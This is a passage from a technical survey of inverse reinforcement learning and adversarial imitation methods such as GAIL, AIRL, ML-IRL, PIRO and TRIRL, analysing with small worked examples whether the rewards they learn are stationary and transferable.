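The reward player maximizes G, and the policy player minimizes it. Once the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, the learner and the expert get the same return under any reward. G is then zero for every r, so every reward is a best response to the final policy.

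In an equilibrium, the reward is a best response to the policy and the policy is a best response to the reward. Only the second condition connects the reward to the expert's behaviour, and an algorithm that chooses each reward as a best response to the current policy never imposes that condition.

If an expert always goes left, a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right makes the expert optimal, so this reward forms an equilibrium with a learner that also always goes left. Swapping the two values breaks the equilibrium, because the learner would switch to right. But as long as the learner always goes left, both rewards give G = 0, so the reward player's side of the game does not distinguish them.

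GAIL's classification loss breaks this tie in favor of a constant reward, because when the policy matches the expert perfectly, the unique best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Other adversarial methods that only restrict the reward to some bounded class may end on any reward in that class.

In the unregularised game, an agent that maximises only return will mix its actions only if they are equally good, so the only equilibrium rewards for the 80/20 expert give left and right the same value. The expert's policy is in equilibrium with these rewards, but every other policy is also optimal under them. Finding an equilibrium of this game is therefore not enough to find a stationary reward. Adding entropy to the policy's objective changes that, because 80/20 is then soft-optimal only for a reward that favours left by 1.39.

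### Is the final reward flat?

The entropy term also keeps the final reward in adversarial imitation from being flat. With this term, the learner settles at a policy slightly more random than the expert's, so the ratio does not reach 1 and the log-ratio reward does not become 0 everywhere. The common summary that the final reward is flat is correct for an objective with no entropy term. In that case, as Arenz and Neumann point out, the log-ratio reward is 0 everywhere once the learner matches the expert.

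Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the objective

maximise over π: H(π) − β KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E)

where KL is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets how much matching counts relative to entropy. At the optimum, the reward is β log(ρ_E/ρ_π), with ρ_π the occupancy measure of the optimal policy itself.

In the two-action world, let x be the learner's log-odds of going left. The reward for going left exceeds the reward for the other action by β(1.39 − x). A soft-optimal learner's log-odds equal that difference, so x = β(1.39 − x), which gives x = 1.39β/(1 + β).

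| β | Learner goes left | Log ratio, left minus right | Reward, left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 78% | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| 99 | 80% | 0.014 | 1.37 |

With β = 1, the learner stops changing when it chooses left two thirds of the time and right one third. The reward then stays fixed too, favouring left by 0.69, half the true amount. The learner's policy is exactly soft-optimal for this reward, so a new agent trained on it from scratch would reach the same policy rather than the expert's.

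As β grows, the learner approaches the expert and the log ratio shrinks towards zero, but multiplying by β offsets the shrinkage, so the reward difference tends to the true value of 1.39. More generally, as β tends to infinity, the optimal policy and reward approach a solution of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as Diwan and colleagues state and Arenz and others proved in 2016. With several states, the reward in that solution can still differ from the true reward by potential shaping.

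A larger β makes the equilibrium harder to reach. In the two-action world, a learner that trains to convergence on each new reward jumps to the other side of the equilibrium and lands β times as far from it, measured in log-odds. With β = 1, it alternates forever, as the 90/10 learner did, and with β = 9, each jump lands nine times as far from the equilibrium as the last. To converge, the learner must move less than 2/(1 + β) of the way towards the soft-optimal policy each round, or less than a fifth when β = 9. A larger β brings the equilibrium reward closer to the true reward, but it also requires smaller policy steps.

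Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, reached a related result for GAIL itself. They modelled training as a system of differential equations, one for the discriminator and one for the policy, and asked whether the policy stops changing once it equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs one half. They proved that the entropy term moves the policy away from the expert's, and that setting the term's weight, λ, to zero restores the equilibrium. They conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the expert even with unlimited data. That conclusion holds only if λ > 0, and Ho and Ermon used an entropy term on only one task, a simulated arm called Reacher.

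Luo and colleagues treat the drift as a fault and correct it by adding a term that pulls the discriminator's output towards one half. In their experiments on five simulated robots, this reduced oscillation and brought the learner closer to the expert. However, it makes the method worse for recovering the reward. The method keeps the entropy term, but its intended end point is a discriminator output of one half everywhere, which is a constant reward.

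### How this fits with GAIL's own theorem

Ho and Ermon proved a theorem that can seem to contradict all of this. It concerns a person who runs inverse reinforcement learning to get a reward and then trains a policy on that reward. The resulting policy is the same as the one obtained by directly minimising

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

Here ψ is a penalty on the reward, and ψ* is the resulting measure of mismatch between occupancy measures. Even if adversarial imitation gives the same policy as full inverse reinforcement learning, it may not find the same reward.

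The proof treats the reward and the policy as the two coordinates of a saddle point. For a fixed reward, the policy's objective is strictly convex in the occupancy measure, because negative entropy is strictly convex, so only one occupancy measure minimises it. Training on the saddle point's reward must therefore produce the saddle point's policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) summarises this step as exchanging the order of the two optimisations when the reward class is unrestricted.

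The theorem therefore describes a stationary reward, but two conditions limit what it implies for GAIL. The first concerns the penalty ψ. If ψ is constant, the policy at the saddle point matches the expert exactly, and the reward there is a solution of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. GAIL instead uses a penalty that makes the Jensen–Shannon divergence the measure of mismatch. Its saddle point is a compromise between matching the expert and maximizing entropy, like the two-thirds policy above, and a policy trained on its reward reproduces that compromise.

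The other condition is that the entropy weight, λ, is positive. With λ = 0, the policy's objective is linear in the occupancy measure, so many policies can be optimal for the same reward and the step from reward to policy fails. Ho and Ermon set λ = 0 in eight of their nine tasks, so their theorem gives no reason to expect that a new agent could learn from the final discriminator in those runs.

The Reacher experiments used λ = 0.001. At GAIL's equilibrium, the reward difference between left and right equals λ times the learner's log-odds, or 0.0014 in the two-action world. The discriminator would output 0.5001 for left and 0.4994 for right. A new agent trained on that exact reward with the same entropy weight of 0.001 would go left 80 per cent of the time, but with an entropy weight of 1 it would go left almost exactly half the time. Estimating the difference from data would take well over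 a million samples each from the expert and the learner, even in this tiny world. The reward is therefore flat for practical purposes, although in theory it contains the expert's preference.

The theorem also describes only the saddle point, not the training that leads to it. Diwan and colleagues object that adversarial training replaces the maximum entropy method's global reward with a local one based on the last policy's trajectories, and updates the policy on it for only a few steps. Before equilibrium, the reward and policy do not match, so stopping early can leave a reward like the one in the 90/10 column.

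### What no-regret guarantees cover

The learner can imitate well even if training never settles at an equilibrium. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee using no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single choice in hindsight, whatever sequence of losses they face.

In the arrangement that they call primal, which includes GAIL in their classification, the policy player uses a no-regret algorithm, and the reward player responds to each policy with the reward that best separates it from the expert. The proof is short:

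1. One choice available to the policy player is the expert's own policy, for which the payoff G is zero under every reward.
2. The no-regret property then keeps the learner's average payoff below some small δ after enough rounds.
3. At least one round does no worse than the average, so some policy in the sequence has a payoff of at most δ.
4. The reward in that round was the worst possible one for that policy, so no reward in the class separates the policy from the expert by more than δ.

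If the true reward belongs to the class, the learner's return under it is close to the expert's, and the shortfall grows only linearly with episode length. This is a strong result for imitation because it doesn't require identifying the true reward. For the same reason, it implies very little about the reward from the selected round, which barely separates the learner's policy from the expert's even though it is the best available reward for doing so.

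Suppose rewards in the two-action world must lie between −1 and 1. When the learner goes left less than 80 per cent of the time, the reward player's best response is 1 for left and −1 for right. The signs swap when the learner goes left more than 80 per cent of the time. A learner that hovers around 80 per cent therefore imitates the expert almost perfectly while its reward keeps flipping between these extremes. The final reward depends on which side of 80 per cent the learner was on when training stopped.

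Averaging the rewards over all rounds removes the flipping. The same inequalities imply that no policy can outscore the expert by more than δ under the average reward. In this example, the average rewards for left and right must therefore be almost equal, or an agent that always took the better action would beat the 80/20 expert by more than δ. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this bound in any environment, so averaging alone does not give a stationary reward.

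Swamy and colleagues also analyse a dual arrangement, in which the reward player uses the no-regret algorithm and the policy player fully optimises for each reward. They note that without an entropy term, the policy typically shifts rapidly as the reward changes and does not settle. They therefore add one and return the soft-optimal policy for the average reward.

Their theorem covers only that policy, but the construction in its proof also supports the conclusion that the average reward is approximately stationary. The entropy term gives the average reward a single optimal policy, which nearly matches the expert, and a new agent trained on that reward with the same entropy weight would reach this optimal policy. However, the proof sets the entropy weight in proportion to the permitted error, so the reward differences that the agent has to detect shrink as the match improves. In the two-action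 world, halving the permitted error roughly halves the amount by which the average reward favours left.

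## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: a discriminator that contains the policy

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a classifier, as GAIL does, but puts the learner's action probabilities inside the classifier so that they cancel out of the learned reward. The idea came from an attempt to reduce the computation needed for maximum likelihood, in which the learner supplied samples.

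### The learner as a source of samples

In the trajectory form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the likelihood contains Z, the sum of exp(return) over every possible trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from trajectories that a learner generates. If q(τ) is the probability that the learner produces trajectory τ, then

Z = E_q[ exp(return of τ) / q(τ) ]

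Dividing by q(τ) is known as importance weighting. It reduces the weight of trajectories that the learner produces often, so the average is the same for any learner that gives every trajectory some chance. In the two-action world, a learner that goes left 90 per cent of the time gives

0.9 × exp(r_left)/0.9 + 0.1 × exp(r_right)/0.1 = exp(r_left) + exp(r_right)

and the learner's probabilities drop out.

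Changing the policy therefore doesn't change the objective. It affects only how noisy the estimate is, and the noise is smallest when the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward. Guided cost learning improves the policy a little, adds its new trajectories to the old ones and updates the reward using all of them. Finn, Levine and Abbeel show that leaving out the importance weights, as some earlier methods did, makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent and leads to poor rewards.

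The noise can still make the objective grow without limit. If no sample resembles a demonstration, the method can raise the demonstration's reward without raising the estimate of Z. This happened often with small batches, so the method adds demonstrations to the samples. It successfully taught a real robot to place a dish in a rack. For tasks where a few demonstrations are not enough to learn a good global reward, the paper suggests keeping the learned policy instead of the reward.

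### Filling in the half of the ratio that is already known

An ordinary discriminator has to learn the ratio between the expert's density and the learner's, so its best output changes with the learner. But the learner's action probabilities are available from its own policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, use them to build a discriminator for whole trajectories. Simplified slightly, it is

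D(τ) = exp f(τ) / ( exp f(τ) + π(τ) )

Here π(τ) is the product of the learner's action probabilities along the trajectory, and f is the function to be learned. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for the expert and the learner, so they cancel from the ratio. The best possible f is then

f(τ) = log π_E(a₀ | s₀) + log π_E(a₁ | s₁) + …

where π_E is the expert's policy. The learner does not appear in it. Finn and colleagues observe that the optimal discriminator is completely independent of the learner, and expect this to make training more stable.

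They also prove that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning. The proof weights a mixture of expert and learner trajectories, which requires the expert's density. That density is unknown, so they substitute the current model's. Ni and colleagues point out that this biases the gradient whenever the model is wrong. The bias affects the path of training, but if f is flexible enough to represent the formula above, that formula is still the optimum.

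Fu and colleagues named the method GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning) and reported its first tests. With 50 demonstrations, it was effective only on Pendulum, the simplest of four tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 461, while AIRL scored 1,239 and the expert 1,538. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the learner a poor signal.

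### AIRL's discriminator and training loop

AIRL applies the same construction to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to separate expert steps from learner steps, adjusting only f.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s).
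4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The average of −log π over the learner's own actions is the entropy bonus. The learner is therefore doing ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as its reward, and the user keeps f at the end.

Suppose the learner comes to match the expert. The best discriminator then outputs one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but the reward inside it is not flat. D equals one half only where exp f(s, a) = π(a | s), and π is now the expert's policy. So

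f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

which is the expert's soft advantage.

This is the log-policy reward again, which is stationary but does not transfer. Fu and colleagues call it heavily entangled, because it depends on what the expert would do in the training environment. With unlimited demonstrations, fitting a model directly to the expert's actions would produce the same function without a discriminator or a learner.

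### Splitting f into a reward and a shaping term

To obtain a more useful reward, Fu and colleagues give f a fixed structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The form comes from the soft advantage. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). The function g can then represent the reward and h the soft value V, and the user keeps g and discards h.

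In the two-state world, the log of the expert's policy is −0.47 for either action that leads to B and −0.97 for either action that leads to A. The split reproduces all four values with

- g = 0 in A and 1 in B, the true reward;
- h = 1.95 in A and 2.95 in B, the true soft values.

The only remaining freedom is to add a constant c to g and c/(1 − γ) to h, which leaves f unchanged.

The shaping term helps only if g depends on the state alone. If g could also depend on the action, then g = log π_E with h = 0 would fit equally well, and the reward would again be entangled.

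When the dynamics are stochastic, f(s, a, s′) is only a one-sample estimate of the advantage, because it depends on which next state occurs. The best discriminator doesn't depend on s′, since the transition probability is the same for expert and learner. A state-only g with a shaping term therefore generally cannot represent this discriminator exactly in such environments.

### What f contains while the learner is still changing

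The formula f = log π_E describes the end of training. At any earlier point, an exact discriminator makes exp f / π equal to the density ratio, so

f(s, a) = log( ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_π(s, a) ) + log π(a | s)

The learner seems to be in both terms. But each occupancy is a state density multiplied by an action probability, and the learner's action probabilities cancel. As Arenz and Neumann show, what remains is

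f(s, a) = log( ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s) ) + log π_E(a | s)

Only the mismatch between the states that the two visit still depends on the learner.

GAN-GCL has no such term, because its discriminator contains the learner's probability for the entire sequence of actions. AIRL's discriminator contains only the probability of an action in a given state, and the learner's state density is unknown. Moving from trajectories to single steps made training practical, but it brought back part of the dependence on the learner.

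The two-action world has only one state, so the state densities are equal and f does not depend on the learner. Each cell gives the value for left first.

| | Learner at 50/50 | Learner at 90/10 | Learner at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log density ratio | 0.47, −0.92 | −0.12, 0.69 | 0, 0 |
| Learner's log policy | −0.69, −0.69 | −0.11, −2.30 | −0.22, −1.61 |
| Sum, AIRL's f | −0.22, −1.61 | −0.22, −1.61 | −0.22, −1.61 |

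In every column, AIRL's f favours left by 1.39, the true value.

With two states, the mismatch matters because it depends only on the state, so g can represent it and the recovered reward becomes the true reward plus log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)). The next table uses states A and B again, with episodes starting in A, and shows what a user would get by stopping training against each of three learners. The last two columns give the chance that a new agent, trained to convergence on the saved reward, moves to B.

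| Learner moves to B | g(B) − g(A) | New agent on log ratio | New agent on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.30 | 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 0.41 | 12% | 55% |
| 62%, matching the expert | 1.00 | 50% | 62% |

When fitted against the 90 per cent learner, AIRL's reward is much better than the log ratio, but it understates the value of B by more than half. The learner visits B too often, and the correction for this lowers g there.

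These figures assume an exact discriminator. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues say that inverse reinforcement learning commonly learns rewards that explain behaviour only locally, for the current policy, because a reward can lose the signal it gave an earlier one, and that this makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce the problem, they train the discriminator against samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

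When the learner's samples include some from older policies, the discriminator should contain the action probabilities of the whole mixture. Suppose half the learner's samples in the two-action world come from a 50/50 policy and half from the current 90/10 policy. If the discriminator contains the mixture's probabilities, 70/30, the probabilities still cancel. If it contains only the current policy's 90/10, f favours left by 2.74, about twice the true amount. Guided cost learning avoids this error by averaging the densities of all the policies that supplied its samples.

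### The dispute over what AIRL optimises

Fu and colleagues justify AIRL as a form of maximum likelihood by showing that the discriminator's gradient looks like an importance-weighted estimate of the likelihood gradient, with f as the reward. Ni and colleagues found that the weights are correct only if exp f, the current policy, the soft-optimal policy for f and the expert's policy all coincide, which happens only at the global optimum. Arenz and Neumann reach the same conclusion and call the connection to maximum likelihood rather weak.

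In the two-action world, if the learner chooses each action half the time and f is log 0.5 for both actions, the likelihood gradient is +0.30 for left and −0.30 for right. The discriminator's gradient is +0.15 for left and −0.15 for right, which is half the size but in the same direction. The two gradients point in the same direction whenever exp f equals the current policy.

Raising f to zero for both actions leaves the soft-optimal policy at 50/50. It also leaves the likelihood gradient unchanged, because adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't affect the likelihood. But the discriminator's gradient becomes −0.07 for left and −0.27 for right. It lowers the reward even for left, the action the expert prefers, because exp f now sums to 2 and must sum to 1 to match a set of probabilities. The gap between left and right still changes in the right direction, but the update is not a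 gradient ascent step on the likelihood.

Ghasemipour and colleagues offer a second account, arguing that AIRL minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancy measures. They put the optimal discriminator into AIRL's policy reward, log D − log(1 − D), and obtain the log density ratio, which is also the reward in their own f-MAX. Ni and colleagues object that f-MAX uses an ordinary discriminator and AIRL doesn't. They say that a fully trained f in AIRL depends on the current policy, so it can't be a stationary reward. Their published equation sets f equal to the density ratio times the policy, but that product is exp f. The missing logarithm doesn't affect their point.

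Their point is correct about f but does not refute the claim about the policy. The learner's reward is f − log π, which equals the log density ratio when the discriminator is exact, whatever form the classifier takes. AIRL therefore reduces the reverse divergence if the policy step is small enough.

Ni and colleagues nevertheless list AIRL with f-IRL and maximum entropy methods as "reward-dependent", or policy-independent. Their own analysis counts against this classification. If a random policy replaced the learner halfway through training, the best f would change unless the new policy visited the same states. AIRL's discriminator objective depends on the policy, though much more narrowly than GAIL's does.

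### AIRL as the maximisation of a bound

Arenz and Neumann offer a different justification, which they call non-adversarial imitation learning, or NAIL. Let π_old be the policy that the discriminator was trained against. The new policy π maximises

E_π[ log(ρ_E/ρ_old) + log π_old − log π ]

The first two terms are AIRL's f, which stays fixed during the policy update. The last two terms together form a penalty for moving away from π_old. An ordinary adversarial method has only the log ratio, without the penalty. The two methods agree for one very small step because the penalty has zero slope at π_old, but they differ once the policy moves further.

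Their argument has the same structure as the expectation-maximisation algorithm in statistics:

1. The objective is a lower bound on minus the reverse divergence.
2. At π = π_old, the bound is exact.
3. Any policy that scores higher than π_old must therefore be closer to the expert.
4. Recomputing the density ratio makes the bound exact again at the new policy, and the process repeats.

If this is right, the learner can take policy steps of any size, as long as each one improves the objective. The two-state world behaves this way. When a learner that starts out moving to B 90 per cent of the time is trained to convergence on each new f, it moves to B 55 per cent of the time, then 64, then 62.

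The published bound contains an error that affects AIRL. The derivation penalizes the new policy for the divergence between its trajectory distribution and that of π_old, which is a discounted sum of the divergences at each step. The published formula multiplies this sum by an extra factor of 1 − γ. Removing that factor raises the penalty's weight from 1 to 1/(1 − γ), but AIRL's objective uses a weight of 1.

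The error matters when a choice has lasting effects. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, chooses the left or the right room, and stays there for ever. The discount factor is 0.5, and the expert chooses left 80 per cent of the time. If the learner chooses each room half the time, AIRL's f is −0.22 for choosing left and −1.61 for choosing right. On every later step, f is 0.47 in the left room and −0.92 in the right room, because the learner visits the left room less often than the expert does.

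An agent that maximises this reward plus entropy counts the mismatch again on every later step, and picks left 94 per cent of the time. Under the next f it returns to 50 per cent, and it alternates between the two forever. When it moves from 94 back to 50, the learner maximises AIRL's objective exactly, but its reverse divergence from the expert rises from 0.08 to 0.22. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round would multiply the error in the learner's log-odds by nine.

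With the corrected penalty, whose weight is 2 when γ = 0.5, the learner reaches the expert's policy in one round. The idea behind NAIL is therefore sound, but AIRL still needs to limit its policy steps. The longer the effects of a choice last, the smaller these steps may have to be.

### What AIRL guarantees, and when

Before the learner matches the expert, an exact f equals the expert's soft advantage plus the state mismatch. A new agent trained on this f may not behave like the expert, as the 55 per cent in the two-state table shows. The exception is an environment where the learner's policy doesn't affect which states it visits. In the split version, the mismatch goes into g, so g, the part the user keeps, is wrong.

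If training converges, the final policy is a stationary point of the reverse divergence. With an exact discriminator and no restriction on the policy, the learner then matches the expert, so the mismatch is zero and f is stationary. For the state-only split, Fu and colleagues prove that g is the true reward plus a constant if the environment meets certain conditions, including deterministic dynamics.

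Both results assume that training reaches the optimum. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) stresses that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that f agrees with the true reward, and that a policy that does well under f may do badly under the true reward. To address this, it adds a supervised loss based on expert data to the discriminator's objective.

Often the learner cannot match the expert exactly, for example because its policy is Gaussian over actions and the expert's isn't. The state mismatch then never disappears. Arenz and Neumann say that a policy that maximises the final f still matches the expert at least as well as the learner did, but their claim relies on the bound, so it needs the same correction.

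The two rooms provide a counterexample. Suppose the learner's design forces it to favour one room by at least nine to one. It settles on going left 90 per cent of the time, the closest it can get to the expert's 80 per cent. A new agent without that restriction, trained on the final f, goes left 64 per cent of the time. This agent is further from the expert than the restricted learner was, as measured by the reverse divergence.

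In 2026, Diwan and colleagues, including Arenz, criticised AIRL on other grounds. They write that its reward is "entangled" with the log-density of the learned policy, unlike a global reward, which a new agent can optimise after the dynamics change. This is consistent with the earlier defence of AIRL, since Arenz and Neumann had already warned that the advantage depends strongly on the dynamics and typically doesn't transfer.

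The criticism is accurate for the unsplit f at convergence, because f then equals the log of the learned policy. It is less accurate earlier in training, when the learner's action probabilities cancel and f contains the expert's instead. It also does not distinguish the unsplit f from the state-only g, which Fu and colleagues introduced to remove this entanglement. Whether g succeeds depends on the environment and on how closely the learner's state visits match the expert's when training stops.

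## Keeping the objective fixed while the policy moves in small steps

Three newer methods keep an objective that depends on the reward alone but improve the policy only a little in each round. This avoids both the full reinforcement learning run that maximum likelihood needs after every reward change and the policy-dependent rewards of GAIL and AIRL. Each method stores one reward and adjusts it, so the reward still reflects earlier rounds when the learner matches the expert.

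### ML-IRL: one policy step, then one reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, treat maximum likelihood as a bilevel problem, with the choice of reward parameters θ on the upper level and the search for the soft-optimal policy π_θ on the lower. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, never finishes the lower level. Each round has four steps:

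1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward, assuming that the learner keeps following that policy afterwards.
2. Make each action's new probability proportional to exp Q.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, and move θ by α times the expert's sum minus the learner's.

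The last step follows the likelihood gradient with one substitution, since the new policy stands in for π_θ.

In the two-action world, where the expert goes left 80 per cent of the time, one policy step reaches the soft-optimal policy because neither action affects what happens later. With α = 1, no sampling noise and a starting reward of zero, the learner initially goes left half the time, so the first update raises the reward for left by 0.3 and lowers the reward for right by 0.3. The difference in favour of left is then 0.60, and later rounds raise it to 0.91, 1.08 and 1.19, approaching the true value of 1.39. Once the learner matches the expert, the updates stop and the difference stays at 1.39, whereas the log-ratio reward would become equal for both actions.

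Suppose someone swapped in a 90/10 learner when the difference was 1.08. A reward step against this learner would lower the difference by 0.2, and the next policy step would undo the swap.

### Why the policy has to change faster than the reward

When actions have lasting effects, one policy step does not reach the soft-optimal policy. Let eₖ be the largest gap in round k between the learner's soft Q-values and those of the soft-optimal policy for the same reward. The convergence proof rests on the inequality

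eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2L ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖

where L limits how quickly the soft-optimal Q-values change with θ. Each policy step shrinks the old error by at least the factor γ, and each reward step adds some new error by moving the target. If the reward steps keep L‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖ below δ, the error settles at no more than 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 200δ, so the reward has to move slowly for the policy to keep up.

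Zeng and colleagues therefore set the reward's step size to α₀/K^σ, where K is the total number of rounds and σ lies between 0 and 1. A larger σ reduces the policy's lag but slows the reward's updates. Their bound on the squared likelihood gradient, averaged over all rounds, has one term that falls like K^(−σ) and another like K^(σ−1). Setting σ = ½ balances them, and the bound falls like 1/√K. The average gap between the learner's log-probabilities and the soft-optimal ones falls at the same rate.

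The theorem assumes exact soft Q-values, but *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that these cannot be obtained in practice. The version of ML-IRL tested on simulated robots uses several steps of soft actor-critic instead, and the paper notes that this version has no convergence guarantee. It still imitated well, beating GAIL on all five robots with a single expert trajectory. On the four-legged Ant, it scored 4,984, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert.

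### What a stationary point promises

By ML-IRL's theorem, the likelihood gradient approaches zero. A reward at which this gradient is zero is a stationary point of the likelihood, which is different from a stationary reward. If the reward is linear, every stationary point of the likelihood is a global maximum.

A non-linear reward does not have this guarantee. Suppose the reward for left is θ² and the reward for right is 0, with θ between −2 and 2. At θ = 0, the derivative of the reward is zero, so the likelihood gradient is also zero. Both actions have reward 0 and the learner goes left half the time, but ML-IRL started at this point would never leave it. A random start avoids this point, but with a neural network the search may still end at a poor local maximum. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for its own reward update and describes convergence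 to a stationary point as the strongest guarantee available without assuming a convex reward model.

Zhang and colleagues obtain a stronger result under stronger assumptions. They study two-layer networks so wide that the output is almost linear in the parameters near their random starting values. Their algorithm takes one step of soft Q-learning per reward step, with a separate step size for each. It gets within ε of a global optimum in a number of steps that grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the number of steps by 256.

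The algorithm finds a best-fitting reward, which may still be a shaped version of the true one. They nonetheless present the result as showing that the algorithm identifies the true reward.

The final reward is stationary only if the learner's policy is soft-optimal for it and matches the expert's policy. ML-IRL's theorem establishes the first condition on average over the rounds. The second requires a global maximum of the likelihood and a reward model that can explain the expert's behavior.

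### TRRO: raising a lower bound on the likelihood

Chen and colleagues designed Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) to guarantee that every round raises the likelihood, which ML-IRL's theorem does not guarantee. TRRO uses minorisation-maximisation, which builds a simpler function that equals the likelihood at the current reward and never exceeds it elsewhere. Maximising this function therefore cannot lower the likelihood.

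In the likelihood's gap between the expert's score and the best achievable score, TRRO replaces the best achievable score with the old policy's:

ℓ_old(θ) = J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π_old, r_θ)

where J is return plus entropy. At the old reward, ℓ_old has the same value and slope as the likelihood ℓ. Elsewhere it is too high, because the old policy is no longer the best response. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty to correct for this and prove that

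ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − C ε, where ε is the largest change in any reward value

The constant C depends on the number of actions, the discount factor and a limit on the size of the rewards. The proof assumes finitely many actions, and the guarantee also requires an exact soft-optimal policy in every round.

The inequality guarantees that the likelihood never falls, but with this C the best step is always to leave the reward unchanged. Changing each reward value by at most ε changes any policy's discounted return by at most ε/(1 − γ), so ℓ_old can gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ). C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ), so the penalty for any change exceeds the gain. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is at most 20 per unit of reward change and the penalty is about 111,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the bound may peak at the old reward,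 but they do not address the problem.

The idea itself can work, because the gap between ℓ_old and ℓ grows only with the square of a small reward change. In the two-action world, if d is the change in the reward for left minus the reward for right, the gap is at most d²/8. Starting from a reward of zero, ℓ_old gains 0.3d. Subtracting d²/8 as a penalty gives a bound that gains 0.3d − d²/8, which is largest at d = 1.2. With that change, the soft-optimal learner goes left 77 per cent of the time, and the log-likelihood rises in one round from −0.693 to −0.503, close to its maximum of −0.500.

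Plain gradient ascent also raises the likelihood at every step if the policy is exact and the steps are small enough. Zeng and colleagues prove the smoothness property that this requires. Improvement in every round is therefore not unique to TRRO, and it depends mainly on the assumption that the policy is exact.

### PIRO: the practical version

Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO) replaces the theoretical constant C with an adjustable coefficient and measures the reward change only on sampled steps. It raises the coefficient when the reward changes by much more than a target amount and lowers it when the reward changes by much less. It also approximates the exact policy with a few rounds of soft actor-critic. The method therefore controls the size of reward steps but loses the theorem's guarantee. On CartPole, the adjustable coefficient led to a final return of 314, compared with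 19 for the theoretical constant.

Even this control may have been weaker than it seems. The settings Chen and colleagues list for their robot benchmarks use one reward gradient step per round. That step starts at the old reward, where the penalty is zero and its gradient is undefined. If the software treats the undefined gradient as zero, the penalty has no effect and the update is the same as ML-IRL's.

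PIRO had the best score on eight of nine benchmark tasks. These scores measure the return of the trained learner, so they test imitation, although Chen and colleagues discuss them as evidence of reward recovery. A small grid world gives more direct evidence of recovery. The true reward was minus the distance to a goal, and when PIRO was restricted to rewards that depend on the state, it learned one that closely resembled the true reward. Although PIRO avoids a full inner run, each round took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 seconds for GAIL.

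### TRIRL: correcting the reward to fit the policy

ML-IRL lets the policy lag only slightly behind the reward. Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning (TRIRL), from Diwan and colleagues, takes a limited policy step and then moves the reward back to one for which the new policy is exactly soft-optimal.

It uses the objective from the discussion of flat rewards, which maximises entropy minus β times the reverse divergence from the expert. The dual of this problem is a function of the reward alone. Each round starts from a reward r and its soft-optimal policy π. In the first round, the reward is zero and the policy is uniformly random.

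1. Run π and train a classifier to estimate the log density ratio, D = log(ρ_E/ρ_π).
2. Form a proposed reward, r̃ = (1 − ε)r + εβD, where ε is a step size between 0 and 1.
3. Improve the policy on r̃ within a trust region, a limit on how far it can move from π. The limit acts like a penalty of η times the divergence from π, and η comes out of this step.
4. Shrink the step size to ε/(1 + η).
5. Recompute the reward from r and D with the smaller step size. This corrected reward and the new policy form the next matched pair.

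D is defined relative to the current policy, as in adversarial imitation, but it is never the agent's whole reward. The update changes the reward's values directly rather than the parameters of a model, so Diwan and colleagues call it a function-space update.

The correction follows from a short calculation. Maximising return on r̃ plus entropy, minus the penalty, gives the same policy as ordinary entropy-regularised learning on

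(r̃ + η log π) / (1 + η)

Since π is soft-optimal for r, log π is the soft advantage, which equals r plus a potential-shaping term. Shaping does not affect the soft-optimal policy, so r can replace log π:

(r̃ + η r) / (1 + η) = r + [ε/(1 + η)] (βD − r)

The right-hand side is the corrected reward from step 5. The calculation does not assume that D is a log density ratio, so the new policy is soft-optimal for the corrected reward even if the classifier is wrong. A wrong classifier does, however, move both the policy and the reward in the wrong direction.

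### One update with two actions

This example uses the two-action world with β = 9 and ε = 0.5, and assumes the trust region gives η = 9. The first learner chooses each action half the time, so D is 0.47 for left and −0.92 for right, a difference of 1.39. Multiplying this difference by β and ε gives a proposed reward that favours left by 6.24. A learner trained to convergence on that reward would go left 99.8 per cent of the time.

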